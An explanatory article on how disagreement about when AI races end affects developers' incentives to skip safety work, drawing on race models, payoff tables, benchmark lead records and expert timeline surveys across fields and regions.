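# Disagreement about when an AI race will end, and how it changes safety incentives

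## What an AI race is, and what it would mean to win one

An AI race is a competition in which companies or governments try to be the first to build a powerful AI technology and profit from it. Much of the research on such races is about the work competitors skip to go faster, such as testing, security or ethical review. Whether a competitor gains by skipping this work depends partly on how soon it expects the race to end, and developers, experts and governments disagree widely about when that will be.

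Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both build AI for designing drugs. Alder expects that within two years one company's system will be so far ahead that it takes most of the business. Birch expects this to happen in twenty years. A six-month safety review would take up a quarter of the time Alder believes it has left, but only a fortieth of the time Birch believes it has. Birch also expects two decades of ordinary sales, which an accident could ruin. So Alder has a reason to skip the review that Birch doesn't share. But Birch still has a problem, because it competes with a faster rival whose hurry makes no sense on Birch's forecast. If Alder turns out to be right, Birch will learn it too late to catch up.

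### The race as a model

Han, Pereira and colleagues noted in *To regulate or not* (2019; journal version 2020) that surveys of AI experts suggest the perceived time-scale differs widely across domains and regions. They therefore built a race model in which the length of the race can vary.

The winner of the race reaches *domain supremacy*, meaning that its AI gives it a decisive lead in one field of application, which wins it the main prize. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, gives self-driving cars, face recognition and genetics as examples of such fields. Competitors advance in *rounds*, or steps of development. W is the number of rounds a careful developer needs to finish, so the race is short when W is small. In every round, the competitors share a market benefit, b, from the products they already sell. Whoever completes the last round first takes the *prize*, B, which is far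 larger than b, and competitors who finish together split it.

In each round, a developer chooses between *safe development*, paying for precautions and moving at normal speed, and *unsafe development*, skipping them to move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A developer that moves one and a half times as fast finishes a hundred-round race in about 67 rounds. The choice depends mostly on the prize when W is small and mostly on the income earned along the way when W is large.

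The model lets W vary from race to race because experts disagree, but everyone in a given race faces the same W. It therefore does not represent a disagreement like Alder and Birch's, which is about a single race. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat a distant target such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks, as a single race, although reaching it would require solving many subproblems whose timelines may differ.

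### Four dates that people confuse

"When will AI win in this field?" can be a question about any of four dates.

- **Feasibility**: the date from which somebody could build a system with the capability in question.
- **First possession**: the date on which somebody actually has such a system, perhaps in secret.
- **Domain supremacy**: the date on which one actor's lead in the field becomes decisive.
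- **Finish date**: the date at which a particular actor believes somebody will win the race. It is a belief, so a field can have as many finish dates as it has competitors, and rivals who believe the date has passed may give up whether or not anyone has won.

In chess, feasibility and first possession came no later than 1997, when IBM had a machine that could beat the world champion. But nobody has achieved domain supremacy. IBM retired the machine, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs today, is free for anyone to download. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that computers would overtake people at chess in 1997 could not have worked out from that date whether anyone would come to control computer chess.

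Surveys mostly ask when AI will be able to do something, but a race model needs the date of supremacy. A developer's behavior depends on its own finish date. For the diversity of time-scales, Han and colleagues cite, among other works, an expert survey by Katja Grace and others whose title asks when AI will exceed human performance, which is a question about capability. An expert can consistently hold that AI will outdo surgeons by 2040 and that no company will ever dominate surgery. Supremacy could even come first, since a company could dominate a field with AI well short of human performance if its rivals had nothing better. Disagreement about capability is therefore only partial evidence of disagreement about who will win and when.

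### When followers catch up in months

Records are best for general-purpose language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. The 17 models that took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks.

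Those are leads held by models, though, and a company keeps the lead when it replaces its own best model. Epoch AI also lists the maker and release date of each record-setting model. The lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held it for roughly 85% of the days from GPT-4's release to June 2026, including three runs of about six or seven months, while Google's two turns lasted 16 and 23 days. The seven-week median alone would suggest a much more even contest.

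Some of the changes are also too small to support strong conclusions. Epoch counts any increase in the highest score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, and it refits the index as new results arrive. In one edition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3. In a later edition, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, and only that edition includes the ninth change of company.

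The leader also depends on the field. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place overall with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, Lee split the score by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. By October, Astra shared the top spot with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

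Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. They matter here because a capability that is free to download is hard to sell at a monopoly price. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months on a stricter test that required the open model to outscore the closed one it was catching up to. The average gap in score was 8 points. Since the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, that gap represents nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month figure.

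Epoch says the true lag may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies do not always release their best systems. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months.

Observers disagree about how large the present gaps are. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Part of the disagreement comes from the units used, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. But Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report as finding that models from the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which never happened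 on Epoch's index. Governments are unlikely to agree on who will be ahead in ten years when analysts with published data disagree about last year.

All these figures concern first possession. They are fairly strong evidence that, since early 2024, having a general language capability first has not by itself kept rivals from having it soon afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about supremacy, because the index doesn't cover customers, contracts or weapons. It also leaves out the computing capacity needed to use a capability at scale. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A follower can match a leader's model and still be unable to run as many copies of it. A record of short leads also doesn't rule out a long one later. For instance, a leader's AI might speed up the leader's own research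 enough to widen the gap.

### When the first mover can shut others out

In other fields a lead of a few months might be enough to win. Suppose a hospital group adopts one company's diagnostic AI, moves its records into that company's format, retrains its staff and gets its regulator's approval. If a rival offers a slightly better system six months later, the hospital group has little reason to switch. Economists call this *lock-in*. It is strongest where switching is expensive or where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

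Lock-in benefits the company that gathers the customers, which may not be the company that had the technology first. Xerox had a computer with windows and a mouse in 1973, but Microsoft came to dominate the desktop with the same idea some twenty years later. In a field with lock-in, a developer that rushes to have the technology first may be wrong about when the race ends.

Military advantage differs from commercial advantage because it doesn't depend on keeping customers. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The four-year American monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence did not stop its main rival from building the same weapon. A military lead becomes lasting supremacy only if the leader is able and willing to use that time to keep the rival from catching up, by force or by threat. People who expect AI to give one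 state a decisive advantage usually think AI would make this easier than the bomb did. Those who doubt it can point to how the American monopoly ended. Better forecasts of when the capability will arrive would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a leader could do with its lead.

How long a lead must last to count as winning therefore differs from field to field. A developer that delays six months for safety work could lose the whole prize where lock-in is strong, but would lose only some months of extra sales where followers catch up anyway.

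### Beliefs about a race have effects of their own

Competitors in a race act on what they believe about it. The sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas stated the general rule in 1928: if people define a situation as real, it is real in its consequences. Sociologists now call this the *Thomas theorem*. The standard illustration is a bank run, in which depositors believe a sound bank is about to fail, all withdraw their money at once, and cause it to fail.

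The American atomic bomb project in the Second World War is an arms-race example. A main motive for it was fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The United States had been racing without a serious competitor, and it still built the bomb.

Han describes a similar loop for AI. Governments invest in AI because they fear missing out, their spending reinforces the narrative of a race, and the narrative makes everyone more anxious. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly influence how the race goes, but they leave studying this effect to future work. Neither paper measures it, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

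The theorem also has a limit: a false belief that the race will end in 2028 can cause real spending, haste and accidents, but it cannot make anybody supreme that year if followers still catch up within months. Belief can draw in money and people, and so bring forward the date when somebody first has a capability, but whether the lead then lasts depends on things like lock-in.

### Three small games

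Whether a developer should care what its rival believes depends on the structure of its choice, which game theory represents with payoff tables. Each number in the tables below is Alder's payoff, and Birch faces the same table with the roles exchanged. The numbers are invented, and the row for safe development is the same in every table.

A *best reply* is the choice that pays most, given what the other player does. Suppose that skipping safety work very probably ends in disaster:

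| Alder's choice | Birch is safe | Birch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | −1 |

Alder does best by being safe whether Birch is safe (a payoff of 4 instead of 1) or unsafe (0 instead of −1), so Alder doesn't need to guess what Birch will do.

Now suppose that disaster is less likely and that Alder expects a large prize soon:

| Alder's choice | Birch is safe | Birch is unsafe |
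|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 6 | 2 |

Unsafe development is now the best reply to either choice (6 beats 4, and 2 beats 0). Birch reasons the same way, so both develop unsafely and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been safe. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Reassurance does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be safe still gains most by being unsafe. Making safe development the better choice requires changing the payoffs, for example through a penalty or an enforceable agreement.

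Let the gain from outrunning a careful rival shrink from 6 to 3, perhaps because the prize now looks more distant:

| Alder's choice | Birch is safe | Birch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 2 |

Alder's best reply is now to do whatever Birch does. This is a *coordination game* with two stable outcomes, one in which both developers are safe and one in which both are unsafe. Both prefer the safe outcome, but a developer that is safe alone gets the worst payoff in the table. If Alder thinks Birch will be safe with probability q, safe development earns Alder 4q on average and unsafe development earns 3q + 2(1 − q), so safe development is better only if q is above two thirds. At even odds, safe development earns 2 and unsafe development earns 2.5. Unsafe development is therefore the *risk-dominant* strategy, meaning the one that earns more against an even mix of the two.

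In this last game, each player's beliefs about the other's beliefs matter. Birch may be sure that the finish is twenty years away and still cut corners, because it has heard that Alder expects the finish in two years and concludes that Alder will cut corners.

All of this assumes that players work out their best replies. Han and colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population meet repeatedly and tend to copy whoever is earning more. The theorist then calculates how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

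## How far experts disagree about dates, field by field

Han and colleagues let the length of a race vary because experts disagree widely about dates, as large surveys of AI researchers show. But a headline such as "a 50% chance by 2047" can come from experts who contradict one another or from experts who are all equally unsure, and the two situations affect a race differently.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

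*Disagreement* is the difference between different people's forecasts, while *uncertainty* is the spread within one person's forecast. For example, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His 25% and 75% dates are eighteen years apart.

A group's forecast usually mixes the two, but it is possible to separate them. Suppose Ada expects a milestone in 2030, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and Ben expects it in 2060, with a standard deviation of 15 years. (The standard deviation measures how far the possible dates typically lie from the mean, and the variance is its square.) To pool the two forecasts with equal weight, toss a coin to choose Ada or Ben, then draw a year from that person's forecast. The distance from that year to the pooled mean has two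 parts, one from the year to the chosen person's mean and one from there to the pooled mean. Squaring the distance and averaging over many draws leaves only the two squared parts, because the cross term averages to zero. Therefore:

pooled variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term is uncertainty and the second is disagreement. Ada's variance is 3² = 9 and Ben's is 15² = 225, so their average is 117. Their mean dates, 2030 and 2060, are each 15 years from the pooled mean of 2045, so the variance of the means is 15² = 225, which matches Ben's variance only by coincidence. The pooled variance is 117 + 225 = 342, and disagreement accounts for about two thirds of it.

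Ada thinks the milestone will almost certainly come long before the pooled mean of 2045, and Ben thinks it will probably come later. Two people who both expected 2045, each with a standard deviation of about 18.5 years, would produce the same pooled variance without disagreeing. If those two were competitors, both would plan for a wide range of dates, whereas Ada would plan for a race that is nearly over.

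### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, beginning with the one that Han and colleagues cite. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents to each survey.

The surveys cover two very similar milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Researchers are supposed to consider whether such machines could exist, regardless of whether anyone uses them.

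| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Those for the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues.)

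These dates come from averaging many researchers' forecasts, and none of them is a typical researcher's answer. In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

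The choice of curve affects the combined forecast less than the method of averaging does. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but replacing them with curves that match every answer hardly changed the average. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, lowers the probabilities for early years and raises them for late years, so the group looks more confident.

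The samples also have limits. Grace and colleagues took names from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, although researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the 2024 survey, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The answers were about 21 months old when they came out.

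In 2019, Zhang and others surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. They invited 2,652, and 524 took part. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do almost all the tasks people do, which is close to the AI Impacts results of 2016 and 2022. The forecast date barely changed over those six years, then moved eighteen years earlier in the two surveys that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

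### How widely individual answers differ

The 2023 paper draws a narrow 95% band around its average curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because the sample is large. Adamczewski calculated that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

He also published the spread of the raw answers. For researchers who had to name the number of years until a 50% chance of each milestone, it looks like this:

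| Milestone | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Full automation of labour | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |

Counting from 2023, 15% of researchers put the date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2030 or sooner, and another 15% put it at 2073 or later. Other researchers were asked for the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, and they differed just as much. For forty years, the 15th percentile answer was 10% and the 85th percentile answer was 95%.

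We can use these figures to make a rough version of the split between Ada and Ben. We compare ratios because a few respondents gave numbers so large that variances in years are useless (the mean answer for full automation was about 784,000 years). For HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, so a typical person's own range covers a factor of ten. Among the middle 70% of researchers, answers for a 50% chance differ by a factor of about seven. If both spreads are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, disagreement between researchers accounts for about half the total variance.

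For full automation of labour, the same calculation gives about nine tenths. The median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, a factor of only 2.5, while the middle 70% of researchers differ by a factor of ten. The result is approximate because the medians come from separate questions and may not match any one respondent's answers. But it fits Adamczewski's plots of respondents' probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, which showed one large group near zero and another near one. He found no such strong division for HLMI.

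More formal methods also give widely different dates. Grace and colleagues list several models built to forecast general human-level AI. One uses a comparison with the human brain to estimate the computing power required, and its median date is 2052. Another estimates how many scientific insights are still missing, and its median date is after the year 3000.

### Differences between fields

Races take place in particular fields, so dates for separate tasks are more relevant than a single date for all of them. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. Each respondent estimated dates for four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

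The researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or fine-tune a language model on its own, by 2028. Within the decade, they also expected it to fold laundry and write a song that listeners would mistake for a hit artist's own work. They put some tasks much later, including wiring a house, proving publishable theorems and solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics.

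The survey also covered four occupations. Researchers expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople around the early to mid 2030s, and surgeons and AI researchers considerably later. If these forecasts are right, a race to automate trucking would be much shorter than a race to automate surgery, even if the same companies competed in both.

Forecasts for different fields don't move together, so a general trend toward shorter timelines is a poor guide to any one field. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier. The 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016.

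Averages also hide how much experts within a field disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and others. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports what the highest and lowest quarters of its experts predicted about medicine and mathematics. The table shows these predictions alongside the range that contains the middle half of answers to two questions in the 2023 survey.

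| Forecast | Low | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 | 30% | 90% | Adamczewski |
| Chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 | 1% | 60% | Adamczewski |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 30% | 81% | Wladawsky-Berger |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 10% | 50% | Wladawsky-Berger |

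The last row is a share of a market and the others are probabilities, so the widths aren't strictly comparable. Still, researchers expected retail sales to be one of the first occupations automated, and they disagreed about it as much as about the automation of everything. The average forecast can put a field close to automation even when many experts think it is far away.

Research on AI itself may be the field where expectations have changed most. In 2023, survey respondents put "AI researcher" among the occupations that would be automated late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations that AI will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Completing such projects is less than doing the whole job, and the extrapolations assume that recent trends continue. But if the extrapolations are even roughly right, the 2023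 respondents were badly wrong about their own occupation.

### How much of the disagreement is wording

In 2023, researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 and full automation of labour in 2116. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines should also be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, yet the two dates were 69 years apart, and still 56 years apart in the 2024 survey.

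Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for all occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when four specific occupations would be automated, then thought of a job that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date.

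The form of the question also affects forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a set number of years, for example 10, 20 and 40. The first group's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the two forms at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions.

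The variance split works for groups of questions as well as for people, so it can show how much apparent disagreement comes from the questions. On the logarithmic scale used above, mixing a group centred on 17 years with one centred on 34 adds about 0.12 to the variance. The variance among people who answered the same form of the HLMI question is about 0.9. If answers are similarly spread in both forms, the form of the question would therefore account for roughly an eighth of the combined disagreement. Mixing tasks with occupations has a larger effect. Their medians are 20 and 70 years, so the choice of milestone would account for about a quarter.

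Most of the disagreement therefore remains. The researchers whose answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ranged from 7 to 50 years had all received the same definition and the same form of question.

Adamczewski raises the possibility in a footnote that a researcher who would have said 34 years instead of 17 if asked differently has no settled opinion. In that case, it would be more accurate to call expert opinion unstable than to say that experts disagree, though Adamczewski still thinks it useful to combine the answers. The distinction matters for a race because developers act on lasting beliefs. A company that has spent billions on the assumption that the race will end soon probably won't change its mind because a question is rephrased. The surveys may exaggerate how far apart researchers' working beliefs are, and they don't directly measure how firmly anyone holds them.

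### Forecasts made in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent forecasts from the eighth wave of the LEAP panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. To meet the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

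The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Combining the median answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). The combined chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is about halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065 and so falls in the late 2050s.

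The institute presents 2039 and 2065 as the years by which experts see a 25% and a 75% chance, so the range describes uncertainty rather than a split between optimistic and pessimistic experts. Measuring disagreement would require knowing when each expert sees even odds and how much those dates vary across the panel. The experts could all give a median of 2050 and still report the same two quartiles.

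The wording of the panel's questions has caused confusion. One question asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated that claim. The institute later corrected it, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still answer 23% because they expect some colleagues to judge the evidence generously. The AGI question also depends on a future vote of the panel, so each answer combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about other experts.

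Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect earlier dates. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Much of that four-year difference comes from the definitions, since the requirements for the stronger one include a robot that can assemble a model car. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers rather than a sample of AI researchers.

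A small poll from October 2026 shows that experts with the same AI systems to look at disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said it can't be built. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower bar than the LEAP definition. With so few respondents, the percentages are rough.

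### Have the panels been too slow?

One forecast from the 2026 panel can already be compared with data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the software tasks are that a model can complete at a given success rate, in hours of skilled human work. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Within three weeks of the survey's start, the record had risen by over four fifths of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year.

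This is good evidence that the panel underestimated progress on one benchmark, but weaker evidence that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, because an AI could do long programming tasks and still fail at much of what lawyers or managers do.

The AI Impacts series offers similar evidence. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date of HLMI moved nineteen years earlier. If forecasters use all the available evidence, new information should push their dates later about as often as earlier. But nearly all of the shift came in two steps after 2022, and different people answered each time, so the series can't show whether researchers are predictably too cautious or were surprised once by language models.

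The LEAP panel shows how the same people respond to news. In 2025, and again after nine months of rapid AI progress, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among all the participants the institute compared, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

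A METR report of 5 November 2026 drew a similar reaction. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the revisions towards earlier dates go in the right direction and many of them should have come months ago, but worries that some people are overreacting. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones thought the report left out too much to settle anything,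 since Anthropic had removed the most important data as commercially sensitive. Because the key evidence is secret, outsiders can now also disagree about how far to trust the people who saw it.

### From capability to supremacy

The AI Impacts dates are all for feasibility, not domain supremacy. The LEAP definition also requires the AI to be on sale, but any number of companies can sell it.

Adding a forecast of adoption would not close the gap. Alexander gives 50% odds that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. A developer could use that to estimate when the market might be large, but not whether one company or fifty would supply it.

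The 2023 survey included a question about intelligence explosions, which bears indirectly on supremacy. Researchers judged the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Progress that fast could make a lead of a few months decisive, or it could advance every competitor at once if they all had similar AI. The question didn't cover which would happen.

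Two people's estimates of when the race will end may be further apart or closer together than their estimates of when AI will reach a given capability. Suppose Alder expects AI to outdo human drug designers in two years and the first company with such a system to win the market immediately. Birch expects the capability in ten years and thinks it would take another ten for any company to pull decisively ahead. They differ by eight years about the capability and by eighteen about the end of the race. If Birch instead expected one company to win by securing hospital contracts and patents six years before AI could outdo human designers, their finish dates would be only two years apart.

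## Differences between regions and between groups of experts

Disagreement about when an AI race will end affects the race most when the competitors disagree with each other. If every company and country had the same mix of optimists and pessimists, rivals would mostly make similar forecasts. Surveys and interviews suggest that opinions cluster somewhat by region and employer.

### The regional gap

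In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers' forecasts differed greatly by region. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports that the combined forecast of Asian respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for North Americans. The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. After adjusting for these, gender and the form of the question, North Americans' dates were nearly three times as distant as Asians', and Europeans' were about 1.7 times as distant.

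The gap varied a great deal between occupations. This table shows how many years each group expected to pass before there was a 50% chance that machines could do the job:

| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

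Asian and North American respondents agreed about when machines would take over truck driving, but North Americans expected retail sales to take twice as long as Asians did. These estimates are noisy. The Asian forecasts put the automation of every occupation about five years before the automation of AI research, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. According to Grace and colleagues, only 97 people answered the question about all occupations, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

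The survey grouped people by where they took their undergraduate degree, and many of the Asian respondents had since left Asia. Someone who studied in Beijing and then spent ten years at a company in California counts as Asian. The Asian group also includes countries as different as Japan and India. The figures show that researchers' forecasts are related to where they studied, but not that Chinese companies expect an earlier date than American ones, because American companies employ many graduates of Chinese universities.

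Grace and colleagues found the gap between Asian and North American graduates again in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the 624 respondents with Asian degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44-year gap from 2016, which was between Asian and North American graduates only. The 2023 comparison group includes Europeans, whose dates fell in between in 2016. Forecasts had also become much shorter overall, which leaves less room for a gap in years.

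Region explains little of the disagreement between individuals. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years, and about 39% of the respondents whose region is known had Asian degrees. Averages of roughly 17 years for them and 28 years for everyone else would fit both that forecast and the 11-year gap. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to split up the variance, such a gap accounts for only about a fifteenth of the total variance. If answers are equally spread out in each region, two respondents with Asian degrees picked at random would typically give numbers of years that differ by a factor of about 2.4, while the averages of the two groups differ by a factor of only 1.6.

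Researchers may not realise how much their colleagues disagree. In the 2023 survey, 671 researchers were asked how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from a typical AI researcher's. 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although the dates they gave were often decades apart. A developer that makes the same mistake about its competitors would assume they expect HLMI at roughly the same time it does.

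Respondents from Asia expected HLMI sooner but were at least as worried about AI. Asked directly about the risk of human extinction, graduates of Asian universities gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for both Europeans and North Americans. On a separate question about how HLMI would turn out, Asian and North American graduates both gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

### What people in China expect

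Interviews from 2025 seem to suggest the opposite. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that do AI research. Participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. One of them, a professor from China, had raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that people didn't think it was possible. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom.

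These reports are compatible with the surveys. The surveys were about when machines could do every task, while the interviews were about whether self-improving AI would set off runaway progress. Someone can expect HLMI in twenty years through steady improvement and still think an intelligence explosion is a fantasy. In 2016, Asian respondents gave much earlier dates than North Americans for retail sales but only slightly earlier ones for AI research, which fits this explanation. The early European date for AI research fits the interviews less well.

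The two kinds of evidence also differ in strength. Hundreds of people with Asian degrees gave their own views in the surveys, whereas the interviews contain a few people's impressions of what others think. Weibo users may not be researchers. Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative. Optimists may also be more likely to emigrate, in which case Asian graduates working abroad would expect earlier dates than those who stayed. Comparing the two groups would test this.

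Other surveys provide little evidence about China. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire that 4,260 researchers completed in the summer of 2024. It was available only in English, and only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China.

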